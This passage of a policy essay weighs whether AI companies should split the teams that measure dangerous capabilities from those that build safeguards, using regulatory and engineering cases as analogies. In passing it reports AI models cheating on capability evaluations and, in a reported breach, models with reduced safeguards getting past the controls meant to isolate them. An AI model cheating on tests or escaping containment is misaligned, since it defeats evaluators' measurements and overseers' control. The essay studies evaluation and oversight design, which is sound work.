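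Measurement teams also make choices that separation would not remove. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol came from three ways of treating the model's cheating, and another department would have had the same three options.

The committee preferred to constrain the choices. Agencies would follow common guidelines, fixed in advance, on how to draw inferences from incomplete data. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency would publish a written assessment that included its assumptions and the gaps in its evidence. An independent panel would then review the assessment. The agency would not have to accept the panel's criticism, but it would have to answer it. The recommendations published by the National Academies point out that part of the benefit comes before the review starts, because people write more carefully when they expect scrutiny.

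Such panels had a mixed record. EPA's standing panel on pesticides agreed with most of the agency's assessments, and its support made them harder to attack. A newer panel on airborne carcinogens never wrote a report, so people were unsure what it had criticized. Some of its members also complained that rigid guidelines stopped EPA's conclusions from reflecting the quality of the data. Any fixed rule for scoring AI tests could have the same problem. The Food and Drug Administration had once handed a dispute about the sweetener aspartame to a panel of three independent scientists. This took over a year, the parties argued about who should sit on the panel, and the head of the agency then rejected the panel's conclusion that aspartame should not go on sale.

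### When assessors know too little about the decision

A quarter of a century later, EPA asked for another review. By then, some of its major assessments were taking more than ten years. It had been working on the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and did not finish until 2011. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008, final version 2009) attributed the delays partly to a misreading of the Red Book. People had taken the conceptual distinction to mean that assessors should be shielded from the decisions their work was meant to inform. Assessors who did not know the decision could not tell which analyses mattered or when to stop.

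The new committee kept the distinction but changed the order of work. Under the traditional approach, a sign of danger prompts the agency to ask how likely and how serious the harm is. Under the revised approach, the agency first lists its possible responses, then designs an assessment to compare them, and finally chooses one. Doing nothing is normally one of the options, so the assessors still estimate the risk without controls.

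For Heron, the company might start with three options: release it with a filter on biology questions, release it only to vetted laboratories, or hold it back. The measurement team would then know to test whether Heron helps people who describe a laboratory problem without naming a pathogen, because the result would help the company choose between the first two options. A team told only to "assess biological risk" might spend its month on other tests.

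The danger is that the team will measure only the hazards that the available safeguards address, as a team doing both jobs might. The committee tried to prevent this by warning agencies not to restrict the list of options unnecessarily and, according to the National Academies' summary, by insisting that managers' preferences must not inappropriately influence the assessment. It proposed demonstration projects to test whether those protections worked. The committee argued for the new order of work from experience and reasoning, as the Red Book had argued for its own proposals, and did not compare the accuracy of the resulting assessments.

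### Europe's separate food assessor

Europe assigned risk assessment and risk management to separate institutions, which the Red Book had advised against. It did so after the BSE crisis of the 1990s, when people caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected British beef. Britain's agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, had reassured the public for years that beef was safe. The crisis and other food scares destroyed much of the public's trust in official science.

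The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks independently, while the European Commission, the European Parliament and national governments manage them. A chart from EFSA gives two examples. EFSA assesses whether certain insecticides harm bees, and the managers suspend their use. It also assesses each genetically modified crop, which the managers then decide whether to authorise. The separation is mainly meant to make the assessor independent of the decision-maker, but the BSE affair had shown why independence from an industry's sponsors mattered too.

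EFSA's founders gave it several practical supports that a separate body needs. It is funded from the EU's general budget, can speak to the public without permission, and can refuse or amend a request for an opinion if it gives reasons. The founders also saw the drawback that had worried the Red Book committee. The regulation calls for EFSA's independence and, in the same sentence, states that "the link between risk assessors and risk managers should be strengthened".

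EFSA has no doubt that the change worked. In Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014), it explained that the split makes clear the distinction between science and politics. A passage quoted in barfblog's *EU vs North America uses of risk analysis* (2014) credits the separation with having transformed the safety of Europe's food, to "wide recognition", though the blog doubted that the recognition extended to North America. EFSA's claim is hard to test because other changes could also have made food safer. The same regulation brought in rules on tracing food through the supply chain and a wider system of alerts, and governments had already banned the feed that spread BSE.

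Erik Millstone, a British scholar of science policy, has been among the most persistent critics of EFSA. Slides by Millstone (2026) report that in 2013 EFSA treated as reliable 62 of the 81 aspartame studies that did not indicate possible harm, and none of the 73 that did. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the counts alone cannot show its cause. The studies that indicated harm may have been worse, or the assessors may have demanded more of them. Millstone thinks the assessors demanded more, and argues that EFSA's advisers are presenting policy judgements as science, with no mandate to make them.

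If that is right, the separation made things worse in one respect, because it hid a policy choice inside a body that is not supposed to make any. Millstone wants the managers to set the assessors' framing assumptions openly and in advance. According to Millstone (2020), the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the UN, has accepted this since 2003 under the name "risk assessment policy", and so implicitly rejected the Red Book's model. That overstates the contrast, because the Red Book used the same phrase for the same thing in 1983, and its guidelines were an attempt to deal with it. The main disagreement is about who should write the rules. Millstone's answer has some force for AI, because deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a danger is not a technical matter, and a measurement team has no special right to decide it.

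Separating assessors from managers did not fix another weakness, EFSA's heavy reliance on studies that companies commissioned on their own products. Since March 2021, EU law has required companies to notify EFSA when they commission such studies, which makes unfavourable ones harder to hide. The EU added this rule nearly two decades after designing the system around independence.

### The clerk and the cash box

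Within companies, the oldest version of this idea is separation of duties in accounting. One person authorises a payment, another holds the money and a third keeps the record. A clerk who both receives cheques and keeps the customers' accounts can steal a cheque and mark the bill as paid. If someone else keeps the accounts, the bill stays open, and the theft is exposed when the customer eventually complains about getting a reminder for a bill they already paid.

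Nick Leeson, a trader at the British merchant bank Barings, ran both its trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades, which allowed him to hide his losses in an error account. The bank's internal auditors recommended in 1994 that someone else take over the records, but nobody had done so by February 1995, when the losses, more than £800 million, destroyed the bank.

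The measurement team resembles the record-keeper and the safeguards team resembles the person with the keys, so the accountants' rule is a reason to give the two jobs to different people. But the rule was designed to prevent theft, and it works because someone can count the cash and compare it with the books. It is less suited to catching honest mistakes by people who share the same assumptions.

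### Effective challenge in banks

Banks face a problem closer to the AI case when they use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose, because a trading desk whose model shows a low risk can usually take larger positions. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on managing this problem, known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to validate each model by checking its design, monitoring its use and comparing its forecasts with what later happened. The validators would generally be neither the model's developers nor its users, and would have no stake in whether it passed.

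The SR 11-7 guidance centered on "effective challenge", critical review by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. Reviewers need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence that someone acts on what they find. Separate reporting lines for reviewers and developers help mainly with the incentive. The guidance therefore treated independence as a means to effective challenge, and called for supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes. It even let developers do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically.

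JPMorgan's experience the following year shows why the other conditions matter. A unit of the bank that was exceeding its risk limits built a new model of the risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives. A separate model review group approved the model in January 2012, and the unit's measured risk fell by about half. The portfolio lost about $6 billion. The bank's investigation, published a year after the approval, found that the model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as intended. It also found that the reviewers had not tested the model rigorously enough and had relied too much on the developers' assurances.

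JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the model's developer, but they were checking its work in a hurry, for people who badly wanted it approved. The case shows that an independent department can review a measurement without improving it. It doesn't show that independent validation is useless, since the models that validation stops don't make the news. Banks also have an advantage that AI companies lack, because they can compare a forecast of daily losses with a few hundred days of actual losses, and nobody can test a forecast of catastrophe that way.

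On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with an approach that banks can tailor to their size and their use of models. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which jointly issued it, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The idea of challenge seems to have survived, since a summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "effective independent challenge" among the points of emphasis. But the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive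 Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so banks cannot simply apply it to the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. It is too early to tell whether looser guidance has made banks' risk estimates worse.

### More independence for higher stakes

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants, among other things, have gone furthest in spelling out how much independence is enough. Their main standard, IEC 61508, requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether a safety system really achieves the protection it is supposed to. How far that person must stand from the people who did the work depends on the stakes. For some stages of a project, the standard measures the stakes by the worst consequence of a failure. For the design of the safety system itself, it uses the safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 of how reliable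 the system has to be. The minimum independence rises in the same way on both scales:

| Worst consequence | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | A different person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | A different person or, in harder cases, a different department |
| Several deaths | 3 | A different department or, in harder cases, a different organisation |
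| Very many deaths | 4 | A different organisation |

The version of the table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* marks the two middle grades as depending on the organisation and other factors. Lack of experience with similar designs, complexity, and novelty in the design or technology all call for the stricter choice, and all three would apply to a frontier AI model. Since OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands, its assessments would belong in the bottom row anyway.

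The bottom row is less demanding than it looks. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* explains that, under a note in the standard, an internal unit can count as an independent organisation if it has separate management and resources. A small company, however, may have to hire outsiders even to meet the requirement for an independent person. The standard addresses how much assessors depend on the people whose work they review, and sharing an employer is only one sign of that dependence.

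This assessor's role also differs somewhat from a measurement team's. Under the standard, the project's own engineers analyse the hazards and build the protection, and a separate assessor judges the result. Applied to Heron, the standard would let one team write both the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, so long as an independent organisation assessed them. It gives no particular support for separating the people who analyse the hazards from those who build the protection.

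Committees of engineers set the grades by agreement, and no trial appears to have compared accident rates under them. Engineers still disagree about how much independence to require. Armitage, in an article published by the engineering company ABB, notes that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, takes a more relaxed approach that does not depend on the consequences or the integrity level. A company can therefore choose how much independence it wants by choosing its method, which somewhat weakens the minimum requirement.

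### Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Shortly after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in its left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA's shuttle managers had gradually come to see it as a maintenance problem. When a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, they decided not to classify the event as an anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

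The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its funding and could not do detailed analysis of its own. Its staff were separate enough from the engineering work to miss the details, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who nearly always had more information. A team that measures an AI model's dangerous capabilities could easily end up in the same position if it were moved into its own department.

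The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA's headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick of *Flight International*, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, analyse hazards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly.

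The board that investigated the *Columbia* space shuttle accident proposed an authority that would both analyse hazards and set the standards for controlling them, free from the pressure to fly. People sometimes cite the case in support of separating those who measure a danger from those who control it, though the board's proposal was nearly the reverse. The case is strong evidence for independence from the production side, but it is little evidence on whether a measurement team should be independent of a safeguards team.

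NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and gave named engineers the power to rule on particular technical subjects. From 2006 it replaced this with a broader network of technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and dropped the word "independent" from the title. The new authorities were based in NASA's research and flight centres, but their funding was separate from that of the projects they oversaw. This arrangement kept the assessors closer to the work, much as the Red Book committee would have wanted.

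It had an early test that summer, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. Before *Columbia*, the concern about foam had not reached NASA's leadership in anything like that form. This time Griffin, who was responsible for the decision, heard it from people who did not work for the programme, and he accepted the risk knowingly.

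The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement might have had little to do with the reorganisation. On the first flight after the accident, in 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again.

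### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a case in which safety assessors became less independent over time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported directly to it. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the FAA instead authorised a unit within the company, and Boeing chose and managed the unit's members.

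On the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. With that rating, Boeing did not have to analyse MCAS more rigorously. In a 2012 simulator session, however, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that it had found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

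The pressure was largely commercial. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. But the case is also more relevant than *Columbia* to combining measurement with control. Boeing both designed the software and estimated its hazard, and the estimate determined how much protection the software needed. A low rating saved Boeing work, just as a score below the warning level would save work for Heron's safeguards team. The simulator result could have corrected the rating, but it stayed within Boeing, which preferred the lower one.

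In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the members of such units individually and barred companies from interfering with their work for the agency. Boeing also reorganised its unit to separate its members further from the managers of aircraft programmes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. The failure was in manufacturing, not design assessment, so it is poor evidence of whether the reform worked.

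The following month, an expert panel that Congress had ordered reported on the unit itself. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to interfere with the unit's members, but that managers could still retaliate against them when setting salaries and ranking staff for layoffs.

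## What the two teams need to tell each other

Someone who wants measurement and safeguards in one team can make a strong case even if interests bias people's judgement. The two jobs draw on the same knowledge, which often only a few specialists have, and a team without it may make worse mistakes than a team with a conflict of interest. OpenAI gave integration as its reason for reorganising its safety work in 2026.

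### One calculation, two sets of inputs

A clear example is the worked estimate of risk that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) produced for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

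Their calculation concerns a novice who spends weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help. Experts use dangerous capability evaluations to estimate the novice's chance of success after a given time with an unprotected model, and Q, the number of dangerous requests the novice makes per day. Attacks on the safeguards by hired testers then supply E(r), the total time it takes to get r requests past them. A novice who would have reached some chance of success after r/Q days now needs E(r) days more:

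p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before they get that far.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers from Heron to have a fair chance of making a known pathogen, and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a day to each request, it takes 120 days, and most novices would probably quit. But suppose the threat model was wrong and 10 well-chosen answers are enough. The same safeguards then add only 10 days, for a total of 12.

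A safeguard builder who doesn't know how many answers an attack requires can't tell whether delaying each request by a day is ample or nearly useless. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that arguments based on such delays are difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests.

Builders need the same information to plan repairs. The hypothetical developer allows itself a month to respond when its safeguards weaken. That was fast enough in a simulation with example figures, where the risk took three months to reach the unacceptable level after the safeguards had failed completely. But a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

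### What each team sees first

The people who measure a new model's capabilities are often the first to see it misbehave. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone building a monitor to catch this cheating would want to read the transcripts.

The safeguards team monitors the company's released models, so it sees how people try to misuse them, which the measurement team would otherwise have to guess. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that evaluators worried about inexperienced attackers could take test prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. At a developer, the people who monitor for misuse are the most likely to have such recordings.

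Measurers also need to know how the company plans to release the model. If it will publish the weights (the files that make up the trained model), attackers will be able to train the model further, so OpenAI expects its evaluators to try that too. Existing safeguards can also determine whether a release needs testing. OpenAI's framework applies when a release might plausibly cross a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, so measurers need to read those reports to know which releases to test.

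Sometimes the two jobs overlap. OpenAI accepts inability as one argument that a model is unlikely to cause severe harm on its own initiative, and the evidence for inability is a capability evaluation. OpenAI also describes tests that check whether a model can get past a simplified, weaker version of the company's security controls. If it can't, the real controls will probably stop it too. These tests measure the model and the safeguard at once, so it is hard to say which team should be responsible for them.

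### Lead time

OpenAI's practice of starting on safeguards before a formal rating only helps if the builders hear about early signs of dangerous capabilities. Suppose Heron's first automated scores arrive in week 1, the advisory group rates the model High in week 6, and a good filter takes eight weeks to build and test. Builders who hear about the scores in week 1 finish in week 9, but if they wait for the formal rating, they finish in week 14, and the company has to wait five more weeks to safely sell a model that is otherwise ready.

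OpenAI followed the same sequence with Astra. It reached a provisional conclusion about the model's cyber ability from a few days of results and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. The formal finding followed 25 days later. In the meantime, OpenAI isolated its testing environments more strictly and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. If the builders had waited for the formal finding, they would have started this work nearly four weeks later.

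Letting capability get ahead of the safeguards can cause serious delays. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, so a late warning about Astra cannot explain all of these delays, but they give some idea of how much work can be held up.

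However, early handover puts independence at risk. Builders who see a provisional score of 61 for Heron, just above the warning level, know weeks before the decision that a slightly lower final score would save them a lot of work. This gives them time to make arguments, some of them good, for lowering the score.

Short release cycles make the timing harder. OpenAI relies heavily on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often. AISI has described three tiers of testing for tight timelines. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Manual work takes another one to two weeks, and full testing by experts can take several more. AISI moves up a tier only when the faster tests find something concerning. A company that releases a new model every two months can fit in the first two tiers, but not if a report then takes two weeks to pass between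 departments.

Most releases may not be so urgent. OpenAI expects that many will need few new safeguards, because those built for earlier models still work. The teams mainly need to talk quickly when a model is much more capable than the last one.

### Findings that few people may see

Some findings are dangerous to pass on. AISI notes that detailed threat modelling often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. In cybersecurity, a full description of an unknown flaw is useful to attackers until someone fixes it.

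If one team of five people knows which laboratory problems Heron can solve and also specifies its filter, nobody else has to know. With two teams, the company must either tell more people or give the builders a vaguer description. A filter built from a vague description, such as "block help with pathogens", will probably block a lot of harmless biology and miss some of the dangerous help.

But a company can clear two members of the safeguards team to see everything and have them specify the filter for their colleagues. It can also replace the most dangerous test requests with similar but safer ones. Clymer and colleagues mention this option but warn that answers to the safer questions may be available elsewhere, which makes the test less realistic. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to limit both teams' access than to merge the teams.

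### Testing without safeguards and with them

The two teams also need to combine their results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that a company must test each model both without safeguards and with them. The study came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and described four possible outcomes:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What it suggests |
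|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Low risk, probably even if someone removes the safeguards |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Perhaps safe for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | Perhaps safe to offer through the company's own service, but not to publish the weights |
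| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a model refuses harmful requests, someone who tested it only with its safeguards in place could not tell whether it would be dangerous without them. The distinction would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrated the point with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with less than 15%, so the knowledge test alone would have missed a large difference in risk. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro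 also complied with less than 15%, so a refusal test alone would have made it look much like o1, but it had answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly.

Few companies at the time reported results for both the protected model and a version that rarely refused. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Outside testers mostly worked with protected versions. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, so these gaps are poor evidence of how well their teams were talking to each other.

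A measurement team can't easily test an unprotected model without help. Developers often train a model to refuse while training it to do other things, so someone may have to make an unprotected version. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as tested "without guardrails" still refused persistently. A hazard estimate from such a test is likely to be too low.

A model tested with reduced safeguards also needs secure containment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had their safeguards reduced so that testers could see the full extent of their cyber abilities, and the models then got past the controls meant to isolate them. Measurers who work separately from the people who build those controls could easily make such an accident more likely.

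### The trouble with repeating the test

OpenAI called it flawed to repeat the capability tests on a protected model. The test questions aren't designed to get past the safeguards, so the score doesn't show how hard those safeguards are to defeat. Suppose Heron scores 68 without safeguards and 4 with them. That 4 could come from a filter that a determined attacker can defeat in ten minutes or from one that takes 300 hours to defeat. Repeating the test also doesn't measure safeguards that work over time, such as monitoring that catches a persistent user or identity checks that stop a banned one from returning.

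OpenAI now chooses a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. Its suggested measures include how much effort attackers need, how quickly the company fixes a known weakness, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Some companies' safeguards were robust, and others failed quickly and cheaply. Rerunning a capability test might well have given all of them reassuringly low scores.

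OpenAI's criticism is compatible with Bowen and colleagues' argument, since they also want companies to test protected models under attack. But testers need to measure more than the effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies also report how well a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards, because it may then give worse answers than an unprotected model. To check this, testers have to compare its answers with the unprotected model's. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model), so even a test of the safeguards depends on the measurement team's work.

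### Tests that the builders haven't seen

All of this favours close contact, except over the tests that will be used to judge a safeguard. If its builders tune it on those tests, it will look better than it is.

Suppose Heron's measurers write 1,000 harmful requests and divide them at random. They give 500 to the safeguards team to improve its filter and hold back the other 500. The finished filter catches 99% of the shared requests and 93% of the held-back ones. The 95% margins of error are about 1 percentage point for the shared set and 2 for the held-back set, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 6-point gap. The random split also means the held-back requests shouldn't be harder, so the filter has partly learned the particular requests its builders gave it.

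If 10 in every million users would get seriously dangerous help from an unprotected Heron, the shared test implies that 0.1 per million still would with the safeguards in place, while the held-back test implies 0.7. By relying on the shared test, the company would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of seven, even though nobody cheated and the builders used the examples as good engineers do.

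Real gaps can be much larger. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available models that screen requests for other models. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of newly written ones. With just 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far smaller than the gap. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. The new prompts also differed in style, so some of the drop may be because they were harder. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points.

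A held-back test becomes less reliable as the builders learn more of its results. Suppose Heron's builders make 20 versions of the filter, each with a true catch rate of 93% for harmful requests, and the measurers tell them how every version did on the 500 held-back requests. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 95% by luck, and the builders will naturally choose that one. Measurers can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail, but eventually they have to write new requests.

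Measurers can fool themselves in the same way. If they adjust their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later score, they will overestimate what the model can do. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and for testing, which is standard practice in machine learning. It does so within one organisation, so a company doesn't need two departments to hold back a test, as long as the builders can't open the file. Still, it is easier to keep a test secret from another department than from a teammate, especially when the whole team is under pressure to meet a launch date.

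### Sharing threat models and withholding tests

A company that separates the teams can keep most of the benefits of integration if it decides in advance what each team passes on:

| Material | Who produces it | What the other team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Both teams | All of it, subject to secrecy rules |
| Early test results | Measurement team | The results at once, marked as provisional |
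| Release plans and records of misuse | Safeguards team | Everything that affects what to test |
| Harmful requests for building safeguards | Measurement team | All of them |
| Harmful requests for the final test | Measurement team | None before the test, and only a pass or fail afterwards |
| Capabilities Report | Measurement team | A draft to comment on |

The threat model probably benefits most from joint work, but builders who help write it might unknowingly steer the company towards dangers that their filter can already block. The two teams can write it together and sign it separately, so that the head of measurement can record an objection if it leaves out an important kind of attacker. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, so a group above both teams makes the final decision.

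Builders should be able to comment on the Capabilities Report because they will sometimes know that a result is wrong. For example, the measurers may have tested a version of Heron with an old filter still running. The builders should comment in writing, and the measurers should decide which comments to act on and answer the others, much as the Red Book committee wanted agencies to answer their review panels. If the comments and answers go to the decision-maker with the report, a stubborn measurement team can't hide a good objection. The measurers should also keep the dated provisional results, so that anyone can see whether an estimate fell after the builders saw it.

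Moving people between the teams transfers knowledge that nobody writes down. Someone who has just built a filter should not judge it, though, and when someone moves to the safeguards team, the measurers have to replace the held-back requests because that person will remember them. OpenAI uses rotation for a different purpose in its advisory group, where members serve one-year terms and the chair is expected to change, partly to bring in fresh perspectives.

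AISI's guidance on testing safeguards fits this arrangement well, although it does not assign the work to particular teams. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards the company plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers find new methods.
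5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The shared threat model supplies the first step, and the builders are the natural people to do the second. For the third, AISI considers it important that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a wider choice of testers, with internal safety teams as well as outside ones. It also includes exercises that set a team of attackers against a team of defenders.

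The people who test the safeguards by attacking them need an incentive to succeed. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer pays its attackers a bonus for getting past the safeguards and gives them no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer to see the model released. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the attackers' requests, except to fix a weakness they have found, as it would after a real attack. This lets the builders learn from the test without tailoring the safeguards to it.

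None of these arrangements creates more experts. If only three people at Heron's developer understand both pathogens and language models, splitting them between two teams could leave each team without enough expertise to do its job. The company could keep the three together and have someone else store the held-back requests, since that doesn't require knowledge of biology.

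## How AI companies have divided the work

OpenAI had one team measure dangerous capabilities in 2023 while other teams built most of the safeguards. By the end of 2025 it wanted a single manager to run both jobs, and by August 2026 it had divided the work by subject. Anthropic, by contrast, moved its best-known measurement team out of its research teams in March 2026. Most of this history comes from policies, job advertisements and news reports, which are better evidence of what a company planned than of how its staff worked together.

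### OpenAI's first design

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the team responsible for designing and running dangerous capability evaluations in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team rated each risk from low to critical on a Scorecard.

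Other teams proposed the safeguards. The ones OpenAI named were Safety Systems, Security, Policy Research and Superalignment, the team that worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Preparedness collected their proposals in a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

Under this design, Preparedness might have rated the hypothetical Heron "high" before safeguards. It would have consulted Safety Systems about a filter and Security about protecting the model's files, then recommended a set of measures. If the advisory group and the leadership agreed, the other teams would have built them. Preparedness would then have tested the protected Heron, and OpenAI could have released it only if the second rating was "medium" or lower.

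Different people would therefore have built and graded Heron's filter. OpenAI later rejected its method for the second test, but the same team could have used a better one.

Even as written, the separation was incomplete. The Security team both implemented and assessed the protections against theft. Preparedness was to help teams such as Safety Systems build tools for monitoring misuse. It could also propose changes to the definitions of the risk levels, although the leadership made the final decision.

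According to The Decoder, a news site, OpenAI divided its safety teams largely by which models they were concerned with. Safety Systems dealt with current models and Superalignment with possible future ones, while Preparedness evaluated the company's foundation models. OpenAI may therefore have separated the people who measured dangerous capabilities from those who built safeguards as a by-product of this division, not to avoid a conflict of interest. That would help explain why it gave up the separation so easily.

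The framework also listed who would receive the team's reports but did not name the executive who would manage the team's head. A board that reads a team's findings every month gives the team some protection, but the person who sets its budget and decides its leader's next job probably has more influence.

### Changes of leadership

Mądry led the team until July 2024. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported that the company had given him a different role within its research organisation. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team day to day. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that the team's standing depended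 heavily on its leader.

In May, within five months of publishing the framework, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, one of the four teams that were supposed to propose safeguards. Johannes Heidecke became head of Safety Systems later that year, after Lilian Weng left.

OpenAI's February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit still described much the same division of labour (OpenAI, 2025). A Preparedness team identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities, while safety and alignment researchers worked on making the models safe and reliable. Platform safety teams watched for misuse, acted against it and passed what they learned back to the safety team.

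By April, Candela had left the post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had divided the preparedness work among several teams, which focused on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had also put all governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had been leading for two months. The Paris update therefore either went out of date almost as soon as OpenAI published it or described teams that were already changing.

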